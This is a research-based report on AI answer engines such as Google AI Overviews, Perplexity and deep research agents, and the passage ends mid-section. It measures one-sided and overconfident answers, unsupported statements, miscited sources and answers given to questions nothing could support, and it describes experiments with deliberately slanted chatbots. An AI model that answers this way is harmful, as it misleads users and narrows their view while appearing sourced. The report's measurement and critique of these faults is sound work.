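# Echo chambers, false answers and weak citations in AI search: the risks to users and how they are measured

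## How answer engines work and the risks in question

An answer engine is a search tool that retrieves web pages and uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) to write a single answer, usually with citations. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its ordinary results for some searches, reach more people than any other answer engine. OpenAI's ChatGPT does much the same when it searches the web, and Perplexity built its product around the idea. These tools take over work that people used to do themselves: choosing which pages to open, reading them and drawing conclusions from them.

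Answer engines pose three risks to users. An answer may leave out views that a page of links would have shown. It may contain false statements. Its citations may be missing or lead to pages that do not support the text, which makes the answer hard to check.

### From a question to an answer

When someone types "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" into Google, the system first fetches relevant text, then a language model writes an answer from it. Google's guide for website owners, which gives this example, calls the method retrieval-augmented generation. Without the fetched text, the model would have only its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from training alone.

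Before fetching any pages, a model turns the question into several searches. Google calls this query fan-out, and for the lawn question the extra searches might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". ChatGPT tends to search in sequence. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks about a class of cancer drugs. ChatGPT reduces the question to a few keywords, looks at the results, and then sends a narrower search. If the user has switched memory on, ChatGPT may also use stored details, so if someone who once mentioned being vegan asks for nearby restaurants, it searches for vegan ones.

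The wording of a question can narrow the answer before the system has read any pages. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) says that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may get different responses. It adds that ordinary search does the same, because it tries to return what the person seems to want. This is mostly harmless for questions about iguanas, but less clearly so when people disagree about the question and the searcher has already picked a side.

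The engine then retrieves pages. Google uses the same index and ranking systems as for its ordinary results, while ChatGPT sometimes sends its queries to outside search providers. A page that is not retrieved can affect the answer only through what the model learned in training. Google says that if most web content on a topic takes one view, the response may reflect that imbalance. For rare or nonsensical searches, there may be hardly any good material. Google calls this a "data void", and weaker pages tend to fill it. Retrieval can therefore narrow the range of views in an answer and introduce falsehoods.

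The system selects the parts of the fetched pages that seem relevant to the question and gives them to the model. A selected passage can lose its context. For example, it may leave out an earlier line that limited the advice to one kind of grass, or the signs that the page was a joke.

The model then writes an answer, compressing its sources heavily. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, put 11,000 queries to several systems and found that the average AI Overview ran to 83 words and listed seven references. The model may also fill gaps from its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* compared ordinary Google results with five generative systems from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. It found that the engines differ substantially in how much they rely on this internal knowledge, and that output can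 change from one run to the next, so two people with the same question may get different advice. While writing, the model can also invent a fluent statement that appears in none of the pages.

Finally, the system attaches links to the answer. A linked page may support only part of the sentence beside it, or cover something else altogether. In its 2025 account, Google says that overviews generally do not "hallucinate" in the way other language-model products might, because it designed them to show only what good web results support. But it tells users on its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, that overviews "can and will make mistakes". OpenAI also warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the source. This is sound advice, but checking every sentence would take up much of the time the answer saved.

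### What a list of links leaves to the reader

*Answer Engines Redefine Search*, in Communications of the ACM, contrasts answer engines with traditional search engines, which return a ranked list and leave the user to sift it, visit the sites and combine what they find. For a question about lawn care, the list might include a garden centre, a university's advice page and a forum thread. The user knows the source of each result before reading the advice, and has a fair chance of noticing when the garden centre recommends a product that the university warns against.

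Ranking in a list of search results also influences what users read, since it determines which pages reach the first page of results, and a false page in first place misleads people too. But users can see the results and make the final selection themselves. In a written answer, that selection has already been made, and a disagreement between sources appears only if the model includes it.

People choose to use ChatGPT, whereas AI Overviews appear in Google's search results without the user asking for them. Users cannot turn overviews off, but after running a search they can select a "Web" filter that shows only links.

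### Words for narrowing

Researchers use several terms for the narrowing of views, depending mainly on its cause. Selective exposure is people's tendency to seek information that agrees with what they already think. A filter bubble is the narrowing that a system causes by filtering or personalising information, a term Huang and colleagues take from Eli Pariser's 2011 work. An echo chamber is the resulting environment, in which a person meets mostly views like their own, whatever the cause.

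Suppose a gardener who distrusts weedkiller searches for "dangers of lawn herbicides". That is selective exposure, and it would happen with any search tool. If the engine has stored that she gardens organically and adds "organic" to her later searches without telling her, that is a filter bubble. If the two together mean that she hardly ever reads a case for herbicides, she is in an echo chamber on the subject. The distinction matters because removing personalisation would not change how she words her questions.

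Huang and colleagues coined the term "answer bubble" to describe how different platforms can answer the same query with different sources and wording, while the user of one platform has no way of knowing. An answer bubble can form without personal data. Everyone who asks a given engine could get the same narrow answer, and a study that looks only for differences between users would miss this.

### False is not the same as unsupported

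A false statement is wrong about the world, even if the cited pages support it. An unsupported claim is one that the cited pages do not back, and it may still be true. In one invented example, an answer about lawn care states that dandelions can regrow from a piece of root left in the soil, and links to a page on mower settings that never mentions dandelions. The claim is true but unsupported. In a second invented example, an answer states that dandelions are annuals and will be gone next year if you mow them before they seed, and links to a gardening blog that makes the same mistake. The claim is false because dandelions are perennials, but the cited blog does support it.

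The two faults can also occur together. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) describe an overview that said Artemis II, NASA's crewed lunar mission, would orbit the Moon, although a page it cited explained that the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another overview said tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the ticketing site AXS, which none of its cited pages mentioned. That claim is unsupported, but comparing it with the cited pages does not show whether it is true.

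Checking whether an answer's claims are supported requires only the answer and its cited pages, so a program can do it at scale. Xu and colleagues used this method to find that 11% of claims were unsupported. Checking whether the claims are true requires knowing the right answer from another source. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for both faults, but a low rate of one does not guarantee a low rate of the other, because a claim can be supported by its source and still be false, as with the dandelion blog.

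### How many people use them, and how often an overview appears

AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026, up from the "more than a billion" Google reported in March 2025 (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). AI Mode, a conversational form of Google Search that takes follow-up questions, had passed 1 billion. Google's separate chatbot app, Gemini, reached 1 billion by October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). AI Overviews have also spread geographically. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran 24,000 queries across 243 countries and found that exposure to overviews rose by an average of 67% within a year in the seven countries that already had them in 2024.

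User counts are a rough measure of exposure, since a person who sees one overview in a month counts as much as a person who sees fifty. The share of searches that produce an overview is more useful. Google says its systems show an overview when it adds something to the ordinary results and confidence in its quality is high, and that they are meant to withhold it on highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics. Overviews may also be absent for breaking news. In an earlier statement, which 9to5Google reported, the company said it aimed not to show them for hard news. Google does not publish the thresholds, so outsiders must infer them by running searches.

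Xu and colleagues did this for 40 days, from March 13 to April 21, 2026. Each day they collected the searches that Google Trends listed as popular or rising in the United States, typed them into Google with an automated browser, and recorded whether an overview appeared. Of 55,393 queries, 7,583 brought one up, or 13.7%. The average hides very large differences:

| Type of query | Queries | Share with an overview |
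|---|---|---|
| All | 55,393 | 13.7% |
| Questions | 4,198 | 64.7% |
| Questions starting with "how" | 535 | 84.3% |
| Questions starting with "who" | 353 | 47.9% |
| Not questions | 51,195 | 9.5% |
| Two words long | 22,941 | 3.4% |
| Six or more words long | 3,608 | 58.1% |
| Hobbies and leisure | 1,185 | 46.1% |
| Health | 278 | 26.6% |
| Sports | 28,446 | 9.8% |
| Politics | 2,166 | 7.5% |

A query counted as a question if it opened with one of fifteen words such as "how", "is" or "did". Phrasing therefore strongly affects whether a query gets a machine-written answer, and people who ask for an explanation in a full sentence are the most likely to get one. Xu and colleagues had no data on users, but they suspect, plausibly, that these people often know less about the topic and depend more on the answer.

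They also read the low rate for politics as a sign of undisclosed editorial choices at Google. This fits the company's stated caution, but the rate is weaker evidence than it looks because it is only two points below the 9.5% for non-questions of every kind. The climate category had a rate of 7.4%, even though it is full of weather forecasts, which are not a sensitive subject. If trending political searches are mostly just names, their wording could account for much of the gap.

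Huang and colleagues found a much higher overall rate, with 57.8% of their 11,000 queries producing an overview. The two results are compatible. Huang and colleagues drew on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches by people looking for information, published in 2019, whereas fewer than 8% of Xu and colleagues' trending queries were questions. If seven out of eight trending queries had been questions, Xu and colleagues' rates for questions and other queries would give an overall figure of about 58%. The mix of topics matters less. Half of the trending queries concerned sport, while Huang and colleagues took 1,000 queries on each of eleven topics, but giving the nineteen trending categories equal weight raises the 13.7% figure only to about 17%. Timing probably plays a part too, since trending searches are largely about events still under way, and Google is less likely to answer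 searches about these.

Estimates from other samples vary even more. The marketing firm Semrush, quoted in Communications of the ACM, estimated that overviews appeared on nearly 20% of all Google queries in May 2025, up from 6% that January. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found them on 97.0% of its English queries and 97.6% of its Chinese ones. Such rates mean little without a description of the queries sampled.

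The trending-query study ran all its searches from one location, in Northern Virginia, each in a fresh browser with no cookies or history. It therefore cannot show how overviews vary between countries, or whether Google treats users with a long search history differently, which is the concern behind filter bubbles. The study is also a little old. By July 2026 Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience, as Pichai (2026) announced in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones, according to Kanchwala, in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. Longer queries produced far more overviews in the spring sample, so 13.7% is probably too low for the way people search Google now.

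## What expert users found wrong with answer engines

People who already know a subject can spot faults in an answer that other readers would miss. For *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) therefore watched 21 specialists, mostly doctoral students and researchers, use answer engines and say what bothered them. Six worked in human-computer interaction, five in healthcare, and the rest in fields such as meteorology, education and artificial intelligence.

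Each session was a 90-minute video call. For 40 minutes, participants searched for answers to technical questions from their own field, alternating between an answer engine and Google Search and thinking aloud as they read. They completed about six questions each. Seven people used Perplexity, seven used Microsoft's Bing Copilot and seven used YouChat, from the search company You.com.

Participants spent another 40 minutes on debate questions. The researchers first asked how far each participant agreed with contested statements from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on both sides of public controversies. Someone who agreed that zoos should exist might then have to search for "Why should zoos exist?" or "Why should zoos not exist?" This let the researchers compare how people treated answers for and against their views.

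### The sixteen complaints

Venkit and colleagues went through the transcripts line by line and grouped the comments into 16 limitations, four for each part of an answer engine.

| Part | Limitation | Raised by |
|---|---|---|
| Answer text | Too little detail to back up claims | 21 of 21 |
| Answer text | Missing viewpoints on debate questions | 19 of 21 |
| Answer text | Overconfident language | 16 of 21 |
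| Answer text | Simplistic writing, little critical thinking | 14 of 21 |
| Citations | Cited source does not support the statement | 21 of 21 |
| Citations | Selective use of what a source contains | 19 of 21 |
| Citations | No citation for a claim | 18 of 21 |
| Citations | No explanation of why the engine chose a source | 15 of 21 |
| Sources | Too few sources | 19 of 21 |
| Sources | More sources listed than used | 13 of 21 |
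| Sources | Untrustworthy types of source | 12 of 20 |
| Sources | Different sources with the same content | 12 of 21 |
| Interface | No way to select or filter sources | 17 of 21 |
| Interface | No chance to clarify the question | 17 of 21 |
| Interface | Extra work to verify the answer | 14 of 21 |
| Interface | Unfamiliar citation format | 12 of 21 |

These are counts of people, so they do not show how often each fault occurred. A participant who found one bad citation in an hour and a half counts the same as one who found ten. Still, every participant, on all three engines, found a citation that did not support its sentence. One healthcare researcher could not find a statement on the page the engine cited but recognised it as true, which most readers could not have done.

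Missing viewpoints and selective use of sources are similar complaints with different remedies. An engine that retrieves only pages in favour of zoos needs to retrieve more varied ones. That would not fix the problem several participants saw, where the cited page gave arguments on both sides but the answer repeated only those that suited the question.

Participants complained that the list of links accompanying an answer included sources the answer didn't use. Perplexity displayed five sources per answer and cited an average of 2.6 of them, while Bing Copilot displayed 4.5 and cited 2.8. YouChat cited every source it displayed, so most of the 13 complaints presumably came from the 14 people who used the other two engines. A long list suggests that an answer draws on many sources, and participants felt misled when they noticed that it used only about half of them.

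Duplicates also inflate the list of sources. In one case Perplexity retrieved eight sources, many of them copies of the same text, and cited the copies under separate numbers. A reader would naturally take several numbers after a sentence to mean that several publishers had confirmed it.

Answer engines create extra work for careful users, who have to read the answer and then its sources. One participant said it would have been quicker to go straight to the website. In practice, people checked few sources. On Google they hovered over about 12 results per search and opened 3.8, while on the answer engines they hovered over about two sources and opened roughly one. The gap is partly due to the answer engines' shorter lists, which averaged 4.3 sources.

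Participants opened an average of 0.48 sources when the debate question matched their own view and 1.72 when it went against that view. They therefore checked fewer sources when the question was already slanted their way, which is also when a one-sided answer would do most to confirm what they believed.

Participants raised two other problems that Venkit and colleagues left out of the sixteen. Twelve noticed that the engines assumed a Western setting, for example by answering a general question about universal health care as if it concerned the US government. Ten found that the engines produced an answer even when there was nothing to base one on. One participant asked about three ideas that no research paper had yet combined, and still received an answer.

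These complaints may not all apply to ordinary users. The participants were between 22 and 38, highly educated, and recruited largely through academic channels and social media. Such people probably want more detail than someone looking for lawn advice, so their unanimous demand for detail may reflect their own needs as much as the engines' faults. But a citation to the wrong page is a fault for any reader, and non-experts are less likely to catch it. The products date from October 2024, and the researchers acknowledge that both the engines and the participants had a Western slant.

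### What the researchers recommend

Venkit and colleagues drew up 16 recommendations for developers, again four for each part:

- **Answer text:** give balanced answers to leading questions, back claims with figures, cut filler, and explain why the engine chose its sources.
- **Citations:** remove or flag claims that have no source, check each citation against the whole page, cite every relevant source for a claim, and list only the sources that the answer uses.
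- **Sources:** put expert bodies ahead of pages that merely rank well, retrieve only what is needed, show what type of source each page is, and mark text that comes from the model's parametric knowledge, perhaps by colour.
- **Interface:** let users give feedback on sources and text, show source details when the pointer rests on a citation, make clear which words a citation covers, and decline to answer when the information does not exist.

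Some of these conflict. Although nineteen participants wanted more sources, an engine that retrieved only the necessary ones might show fewer. Listing only the sources used would end one kind of false impression, but it would also hide useful pages. In an earlier version of the study, *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), for example, one Perplexity user found a listed article that the answer had not used and judged it much more reliable than those cited.

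The study did not test whether the recommendations work, but it offers a little evidence about one of them, which is to show source details when users hover. Bing Copilot already did this, and its users said it helped them understand where information came from. However, they hovered over no more sources than the other groups did and opened the fewest, 0.76 per search compared with 1.29 for Perplexity users. The difference may be due to chance, since each group had only seven people, but the results give no sign that the feature made users check sources more.

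### From complaints to metrics

Answer engines change faster than anyone can repeat the interviews. *DeepTRACE*, a paper by Venkit, Laban and colleagues for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, therefore converts many of the complaints into eight metrics that a program can calculate. It leaves out complaints about the interface, which cannot be measured from the text of an answer.

The program types a question into a public website and saves the answer, the citations and the addresses of the listed sources. A model judge (a language model that grades another system's output) splits the answer into statements and marks each as relevant or filler. For debate questions, it also labels each statement as agreeing with the question's slant, disagreeing with it or neutral, and rates the confidence of the language from 1 to 5. The program then downloads the full text of each source and builds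 two grids, each with a row per statement and a column per source.

In the citation matrix, a cell contains 1 if the statement cites the source and 0 if it does not. In the factual-support matrix, a cell contains 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the answer cites it there. The first matrix comes straight from the answer, but for the second, the judge has to compare every statement with every source.

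In an invented example, someone asks an answer engine, "Why should towns ban lawn weedkillers?" The engine lists three sources, from a town council, a gardening magazine and a beekeepers' club, and writes four statements.

| Statement | Cites council | Cites magazine | Cites beekeepers | Council supports | Magazine supports | Beekeepers support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain washes weedkiller off lawns into streams. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
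| Weedkiller destroys the clover that bees feed on. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bans lower the cost of treating tap water. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| There is a lot to consider here. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three "cites" columns form the citation matrix, and the three "supports" columns form the factual-support matrix. The remark that there is a lot to consider is filler. The eight metrics are as follows.

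| Metric | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | The answer lacks statements on one side of the debate | Yes |
| Overconfident answer | The answer is one-sided and scores 5 out of 5 for confidence | Yes, if it scores 5 |
| Relevant statements | Share of all statements that help to answer the question | 3/4 |
| Uncited sources | Share of listed sources that the answer never cites | 1/3 |
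| Unsupported statements | Share of relevant statements that no listed source supports | 1/3 |
| Source necessity | Fewest sources that could support all the supported statements, as a share of those listed | 2/3 |
| Citation accuracy | Share of citations whose source supports the statement | 2/4 |
| Citation thoroughness | Share of all supporting statement-source pairs that the answer cites | 2/3 |

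Citation accuracy is the share of an answer's citations that are correct, and is close to what other researchers call citation precision. Citation thoroughness is the share of supporting source-statement pairs that the answer cites. If C is a cell of the citation matrix and S is the matching cell of the factual-support matrix, accuracy is the sum of C × S divided by the sum of C, and thoroughness is the sum of C × S divided by the sum of S. Here the answer makes four citations, and two are correct, both for the statement about streams, so its accuracy is 2/4. There are three pairs in which a source supports a statement, so its thoroughness is 2/3.

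The statement about clover shows why one metric is not enough. It counts as supported because the beekeepers' page backs it, but its citation is inaccurate because the engine cited the magazine, where a reader would find no support for it. The statement about tap water is unsupported whichever source the engine cites.

Source necessity is meant to expose redundant sources. In the example, the council's page and the magazine support the same statement, so one of them is redundant. The paper's method for finding the smallest set of sources is less reliable than it looks, because its algorithm pairs sources with statements. If two identical pages support the same two statements, the algorithm can pair one page with each statement and count both as necessary. If the program works as described, it may miss some of the duplicates that participants complained about.

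The test for one-sidedness is crude, which favours the engines. An answer with twenty sentences for the ban and one against it would count as two-sided.

### Results for search modes and deep research

Venkit and colleagues tested ordinary search modes and deep research agents on 303 questions, of which 168 were debate questions and 135 came from the experts' own fields. Deep research agents run many searches by themselves and write a long cited report. All figures in the table are percentages.

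| System | One-sided | Over-confident | Relevant | Uncited sources | Unsupported | Source necessity | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Search** | | | | | | | | |
| You.com | 51.6 | 19.4 | 75.5 | 1.1 | 30.8 | 69.0 | 68.3 | 24.4 |
| Bing Copilot | 48.7 | 29.5 | 79.3 | 36.2 | 23.1 | 50.4 | 65.8 | 20.5 |
| Perplexity | 83.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 | 8.4 | 31.6 | 68.9 | 49.0 | 23.0 |
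| GPT-4.5 | 90.4 | 70.7 | 85.4 | 0.0 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 39.8 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 16.4 | 41.1 | 51.7 | 58.9 | 32.8 | 31.4 | 17.9 |
| **Deep research** | | | | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 15.2 | 87.5 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| You.com | 63.1 | 19.6 | 45.5 | 66.3 | 74.6 | 63.2 | 72.3 | 83.5 |
| You.com ARI | 0.0 | n/a | 37.2 | 0.0 | 62.9 | 42.7 | 39.3 | 96.8 |
| Perplexity | 63.1 | 5.6 | 22.5 | 57.5 | 97.5 | 5.5 | 58.0 | 9.1 |
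| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8 | 0.0 | 13.2 | 32.6 | 90.2 | 31.2 | 62.1 | 13.2 |
| Gemini | 80.1 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 14.5 | 53.6 | 33.1 | 50.3 | 27.1 |

In search mode, between about half and nine-tenths of the answers to debate questions were one-sided. Perplexity gave one-sided, fully confident answers in 82% of cases. Its answers averaged 19 statements, more than those of You.com, Bing Copilot or GPT-4.5, so short answers do not explain the missing arguments. Between 23% and 59% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source.

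The researchers summarized citation accuracy as 40% to 80%, though GPT-5's search mode scored only 31%. Some of the inaccurate citations were avoidable, because the engines often had a page that supported the statement but cited a different one, as in the clover example.

Five of the six deep research modes still gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions. GPT-5's deep research mode, for example, mostly argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why we should ban it, and mostly argued against a ban when asked why we should not. The exception was You.com's ARI mode, which listed about 199 sources per answer and gave no one-sided answers. Venkit and colleagues do not discuss that result, so it is hard to know whether ARI was balanced or the measurement was faulty.

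They do credit deep research with reducing overconfidence, which stayed below 20% in every deep research mode with a score. But GPT-5's overconfidence was almost the same in deep research (15%) as in ordinary search (16%), while the older GPT-4.5 scored 71% in ordinary search. The newer model, rather than deep research, seems to have made the difference. Copilot's Think Deeper mode was never overconfident by this definition, yet 95% of its answers to debate questions were one-sided.

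Whether deep research improved sourcing depended on the product. With GPT-5, the share of unsupported statements fell from 59% in search to 12.5% in deep research, and citation accuracy rose from 31% to 79%. With You.com, Perplexity and Copilot, the share of unsupported statements was far higher in deep research than in search. GPT-5's deep research reports averaged 142 statements and about 200 citations. At the measured rates, one report would contain about 15 unsupported statements and about 40 inaccurate citations, more than most people would check.

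### How much weight the numbers can bear

Someone who asks "Why should we ban bottled water?" while preparing for a debate may want reasons on only one side, and a one-sided answer is arguably what they need. The participants objected that the engines left out arguments contained in their own sources, which the one-sidedness metric does not check. Venkit and colleagues also did not apply the metric to a page of Google results for the same questions. The figures therefore show that one-sided answers were common, but not that answer engines narrow a person's view more than a list of links does.

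The metrics also do not test whether an answer is true, only whether its sources support it.

Most of the figures depend on a model judge. The researchers compared it with human annotators on 100 decisions about whether a source supported a statement, and found a correlation of 0.62, which they call moderate. If the judge and the humans each marked half of the statements as supported, they would have agreed on about 81 of the 100. The correlation for confidence was somewhat higher, at 0.72. The paper reports no such check for the labels that decide whether an answer is one-sided. About 15% of the source pages would not load, often because of a paywall. The researchers excluded these pages, so a statement that relied on one could count as unsupported. They argue, reasonably, that most users could not have opened the pages either.

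Venkit and colleagues date their results to August 27, 2025, but some of the data are older. The figures for You.com, Bing Copilot and Perplexity in search mode match those in *Search Engines in an AI Era*, from October 2024. The two correlations also match, although the earlier version used GPT-4o as the judge and the later one names GPT-5. The older search data weaken the comparison with deep research for those three companies, because the products had probably changed in the meantime.

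The newer columns also seem to contain errors. For GPT-5 in both modes and for ARI, the percentages of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%. The definitions don't require this, since the first is a share of all statements and the second a share of the relevant ones. One figure seems to have been derived from the other, which would cast doubt on the 12.5% unsupported share that makes GPT-5's deep research look well supported. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the discussion.

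Perplexity's deep research figures are hard to reconcile. Its reports averaged 30 statements, about seven of them relevant. If 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support, the average report contained less than one supported relevant statement. But its citation rate and citation accuracy imply three or four correct citations per report, and a correct citation can only belong to a supported statement. These citations are unlikely to all belong to irrelevant statements, because under the judge's instructions, sentences with a citation are almost always relevant. Variation between reports is probably not large enough to explain the discrepancy.

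The search-mode figures for You.com, Bing Copilot and Perplexity are more trustworthy because they show no such contradictions and agree with what participants saw on those engines. The deep research figures are more useful as a sign that quality differs widely between products than as precise scores.

### Newer tests

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the eight metrics on 2026 products, but other tests of deep research agents measure some of the same things. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined whether the links in the agents' reports work, whether the linked pages are relevant, and whether they support the claims. The links generally worked and led to relevant pages. Factual accuracy, the measure of whether pages support the claims, was the lowest of the three scores for every provider. It fell when the agents searched more deeply, while the other two scores held steady. A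 reader who checks only that a link opens a relevant page would not notice the decline.

Another benchmark, made up of 100 PhD-level research tasks, gives higher scores for citation accuracy. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes its results as 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The OpenAI figure is close to the 79% that Venkit and colleagues found for GPT-5's deep research, although the questions were different. Venkit and colleagues did not test Claude, so the top of their 40% to 80% range is not necessarily the best such systems could do.

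*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines deep research systems in which several agents take notes and a lead agent, the orchestrator, writes the report. In one case, a note cited the 1992 shareholder letter of the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, and the orchestrator paraphrased the note but dropped the citation. In another, a passage about central banks' reserves had a different World Bank citation in the report from the one in the notes. The notes cited sources for both claims and the errors arose when the report was written, so searching more pages would not have prevented them.

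## How people's own questions narrow what they find

Venkit and colleagues tested answer engines on debate questions that they supplied and deliberately slanted to one side. Outside a study, people choose their own words, which may favour what they already believe. They may word questions this way more often in a chat box than in a search box.

### The same documents behind a search engine and a chatbot

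Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested this with 115 people in the United States. Each person got one of three topics: universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities (cities that limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement), or canceling student loan debt. Participants first rated their position on a six-point scale with no midpoint, so everyone had to take a side. They then made at least three searches and wrote an essay of 50 to 100 words.

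The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three tools. Forty used a plain search engine, which listed articles by title with a short preview. Another 38 used a chatbot that retrieved passages and wrote an answer from them, using a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The remaining 37 used the same chatbot with links to its sources. For each topic, all three tools searched the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral. The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral.

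Sharma and colleagues then looked at what people typed. A confirmatory query is a question phrased to favour the view the searcher already holds. Someone who supports the funding and asks "What are the benefits of giving federal funding to sanctuary cities?" has made one. An opponent who asks the same thing has made a query against their own view. Coders who did not know which tool a person had used labelled all 391 queries, and each participant received a score:

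confirmatory query score = (queries for own view − queries against it) ÷ all queries

A person who asks three questions that favor their own side and two that favor the other scores (3 − 2) ÷ 5 = 20%. Neutral questions count only in the total, so someone who asks one question that favors their own side and four neutral ones also scores 20%, despite searching quite differently.

Search-engine users scored 1.5% on average. Chatbot users scored 15.0% without references and 16.2% with them, both significantly higher. Adding references made little difference, perhaps because participants clicked an average of only 0.43 per session.

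These percentages rest on few queries. The 38 people with the plain chatbot typed about 134 in total, so a score of 15% means roughly 20 more queries for their own side than against it, or about one extra for every two people. Most queries probably took no side. The paper reports that participants overall made 20.2% of their queries for their own view and 5.2% against it. The difference is exactly 15.0, which matches the plain chatbot group's score and not the 10.7 average of all three groups. The figures therefore seem to describe only the plain chatbot group. If so, about three-quarters of what its members typed was neutral or not a query.

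### What did not change

The slant in the questions did not carry over into people's attitudes or essays.

| Measure | Search engine | Chatbot | Chatbot with references | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory query score | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% | Yes |
| Attitude change towards own side, in points | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 | No |
| Essay sentences for own side minus those against | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% | No |
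| Extra agreement with own side's article | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 | Yes |
| Extra trust in own side's article | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.89 | Only with references |
| Extra extremeness seen in own side's article | −0.53 | −1.11 | −1.08 | No |

Attitudes moved by less than a tenth of a point in every group. Essays leaned towards the writer's own side by about 35 percentage points, whichever tool the writer used. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the neutral chatbot gave people fairly balanced material even when they asked for one side.

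The last three rows come from two new articles, one for each side, that participants read at the end. Chatbot users favoured the article on their own side more strongly, which the paper treats as a sign of polarisation. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence on queries. Participants rated the articles only once, so the size of the gap before the search is unknown. Adjusting for each person's starting attitude helps, but a six-point rating is a rough measure of how firmly someone holds a view. The chatbot groups also reported no change in attitude, which is odd given how much more they agreed with their own side's article.

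The null results do not rule out modest effects, which the experiment could easily have missed with about 40 people per group. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads allows for a true difference of about a third of a point in attitude change, or about 20 percentage points in essays. The researchers also told the chatbot to stay neutral, which largely kept slanted questions from producing slanted answers. Commercial engines do not reliably stay neutral, as the many one-sided answers in Venkit and colleagues' tests showed.

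People can also narrow their reading after asking a neutral question. Search-engine users in this experiment opened an average of 4.5 articles that supported their view and 3.3 that opposed it. Chatbot users spent 117 seconds reading answers that agreed with their view and 79 seconds on answers that did not. The confirmatory query score does not measure either habit. Search-engine users' choice of articles may therefore have had some of the same effect as chatbot users' choice of questions, which would help explain why the essays came out the same.

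Other research gives little reason to expect attitudes to change after 20 minutes. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, manipulated video recommendations for nearly 9,000 people to create filter bubbles and found limited effects on polarization. Chatbots can have larger effects when they are set up to persuade. In experiments with 76,977 people, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that training models for persuasion made them up to 51% more persuasive, and that prompting methods made them up to 27% more persuasive. An ordinary search tool isn't set up to persuade, but its answers could still favor one side.

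### When the chatbot takes a side

For their second study, Sharma and colleagues built slanted versions of the chatbot. They removed the documents on one side of each topic, kept the neutral ones, and instructed GPT-4 to favour the remaining view. They recruited 148 new people and gave each a chatbot slanted either towards or against their opinion. The 75 chatbot users from the first study served as the neutral group, for a total of 223 participants.

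| Measure | Chatbot shares user's view | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot opposes user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory query score | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Attitude change towards own side, in points | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Essay sentences for own side minus those against | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Extra agreement with own side's article | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |
| Extra trust in own side's article | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

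A chatbot that shared the user's view nearly tripled the confirmatory query score. People using it made about one and a half more queries for their own side than against it, compared with about half a query more in the neutral group. Because people read answers before asking follow-up questions, a small lean at the start could grow during the session. For example, someone might ask about the benefits of sanctuary cities, read only about benefits, and then ask for more of them.

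The opposing chatbot lowered the score only slightly, from 15.6% to 12.3%, and the difference was not significant. It did seem to affect the essays, which leaned towards the writer's side less than half as much as those in the neutral group, though this difference was only on the edge of significance (p = 0.05). People apparently used the opposing material they were given without starting to ask for it.

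The shift in attitudes was small. People with a like-minded chatbot moved 0.27 points further towards their own side, and the comparison with the neutral group narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). The neutral group had taken part in an earlier round, so people were not randomly assigned between it and the two slanted groups. The comparison between the two slanted chatbots is more reliable, and it showed large differences in both queries and essays.

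Users did not reliably notice when the chatbot agreed with them. When asked whether the system was biased, people with the like-minded version did not answer significantly differently from the neutral group. People with the opposing version noticed a bias. Users who rely on their own sense of fairness would therefore miss a slant toward their own views, which is the kind that narrows their search.

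A more recent paper, *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), found a stronger effect on attitudes. Its experiment gave people AI search results slanted for or against ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. The slant strongly affected people's opinions of the policy, while a flattering tone had a smaller effect. People who had already come across ranked-choice voting were less affected. Familiarity may also explain why attitudes moved so little in the earlier study, since most Americans have heard arguments about health care and student debt many times.

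### Why people might ask a chatbot more slanted questions

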